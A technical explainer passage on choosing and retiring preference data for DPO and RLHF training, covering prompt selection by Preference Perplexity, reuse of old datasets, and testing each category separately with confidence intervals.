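A developer can also reduce the cost of fresh data by choosing the prompts the policy is likely to learn most from. *Less is More* (2025) reports improvements of 3% to 8% on AlpacaEval 2 from training on a selected 10% of UltraFeedback. But its method scores pairs of existing responses, so a developer collecting fresh data must still generate responses to every prompt.

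DOTA, described in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), chooses the prompts first. Its measure, Preference Perplexity, estimates the size of the gradient a pair would produce, or how strongly the pair would change the model. A large gradient suggests the policy has not yet learned the preference. A pair with an obvious difference in quality can therefore have little value if the policy already ranks it confidently.

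Calculating gradients for every pair normally requires running both the policy and the reference model. Zhang and colleagues show that the reference model has little effect on the estimate as long as training keeps the two models close. Preference Perplexity therefore uses only the relative probabilities of the two responses under the current policy, which take a single run to compute. DOTA works in repeated cycles and generates responses for only a small subset of the prompts. In experiments with three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut total computation to about a third without reducing performance across 13 tasks.

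This saving may not carry over to human labels, because a reward model labeled the pairs in these experiments. Large gradients can also come from mislabeled pairs, which DPO weights more heavily as training progresses. A developer using such a measure with noisy human labels should have a second person check some of the highest-scoring pairs.

Evidence on selecting data by expected value is mixed. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin et al. (2026) use the model being trained to choose which pairs to label, and report better results than existing selection methods. Oh and colleagues tested a different method, which favors prompts where the policy is uncertain and pairs with a large difference in implied reward. It brought no consistent improvement in win rate over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long, but it prevented some severe losses of ability in a 2-billion-parameter model. Random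 selection is therefore a necessary baseline, and it is simple to run.

Spreading the budget over more prompts is another inexpensive option. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) finds that, when every response costs the same, its error bound is lowest with one response per prompt. Extra responses to the same prompt make more sense when they cost less than the first. Preference pairs need at least two responses per prompt, but the result fits Ai2's finding that new prompts helped more than extra pairs from old prompts.

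### What to do with an exhausted dataset

An exhausted dataset may still be useful in a mixture. In *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) decide between old and fresh data separately for each pair. A small network assigns each old pair a weight w between 0 and 1, based on how well the policy already agrees with it. With probability 1 − w, the policy generates new responses to the prompt, a reward model ranks them, and training gives weight w to the old pair and 1 − w to the new one. At w = 0.7, for example, the policy has a 30% chance of generating new responses, and if it does, the old pair still gets 70% of the weight. The method outperformed training that used fresh pairs for every prompt and needed 42% fewer new annotations, though these came from a reward model.

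Combining all the available datasets is less promising. When Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the public datasets they had collected, it scored 68.9 on average, compared with 69.4 for a model trained on the best single dataset. Djuhera and colleagues instead selected pairs from five datasets by quality and type of task. Their mixture was 30% smaller than the best individual dataset and produced better models.

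The prompts can also serve as regression tests, which check whether a new model has lost something an older one could do. The developer has each new model answer the same prompts and asks a judge to compare the answers with those of the last released model. This works best with prompts kept out of training.

Old pairs can also help a model retain earlier skills through rehearsal, as in Meta's training. To check, a developer can train one policy with a small share of old pairs and another without them, then test both on the skills those pairs cover. If leaving them out does no measurable harm, the developer can retire the dataset. Pairs whose labels contradict the current guidelines should be dropped sooner, unless they are relabeled. Keeping an archived copy costs little and lets the developer reverse the decision.

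### Different decisions for different categories

A single rule for a whole dataset may be too crude, because the same pairs can stop improving style while still improving safety or performance in a language that few users speak. Two studies support this by showing that the effect of preference data varies by task. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs from an online forum, using each pair once. With more data, the models kept getting better at detecting deliberately flawed answers. On questions with clear right answers, larger models benefited most, and on subjective preferences the models did not improve consistently. In DPO experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, a dataset of coding preferences raised a Llama model's score on a programming test from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on a science reasoning test from 55.0 to 45.1.

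A developer can run the same comparisons separately for each category, but this takes a larger test. If 2,400 comparisons cover eight categories equally, each category gets 300, and its interval is plus or minus 5.7 points. Rare categories need oversampling. If 2% of prompts are in Swahili, a random sample of 2,400 contains only about 48, which gives an interval of about plus or minus 14 points. Adding Swahili prompts until there are 600 narrows the interval to plus or minus 4 points. The developer can then give them their normal 2% weight when calculating the overall win rate.

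Testing many categories also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed, eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold still have a 34% chance of producing at least one significant difference. The developer should therefore repeat any surprising result on new prompts before acting on it.

The standard of proof can also differ by category. A developer can reasonably drop old style pairs once they bring no measurable gain, but might keep old safety pairs until a test shows that removing them raises the failure rate by no more than a fixed amount, such as half a percentage point. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer would then retire the style pairs but keep the safety pairs. Since style pairs can also affect safety, the policy trained on the final mixture still has to pass the tests in every category.
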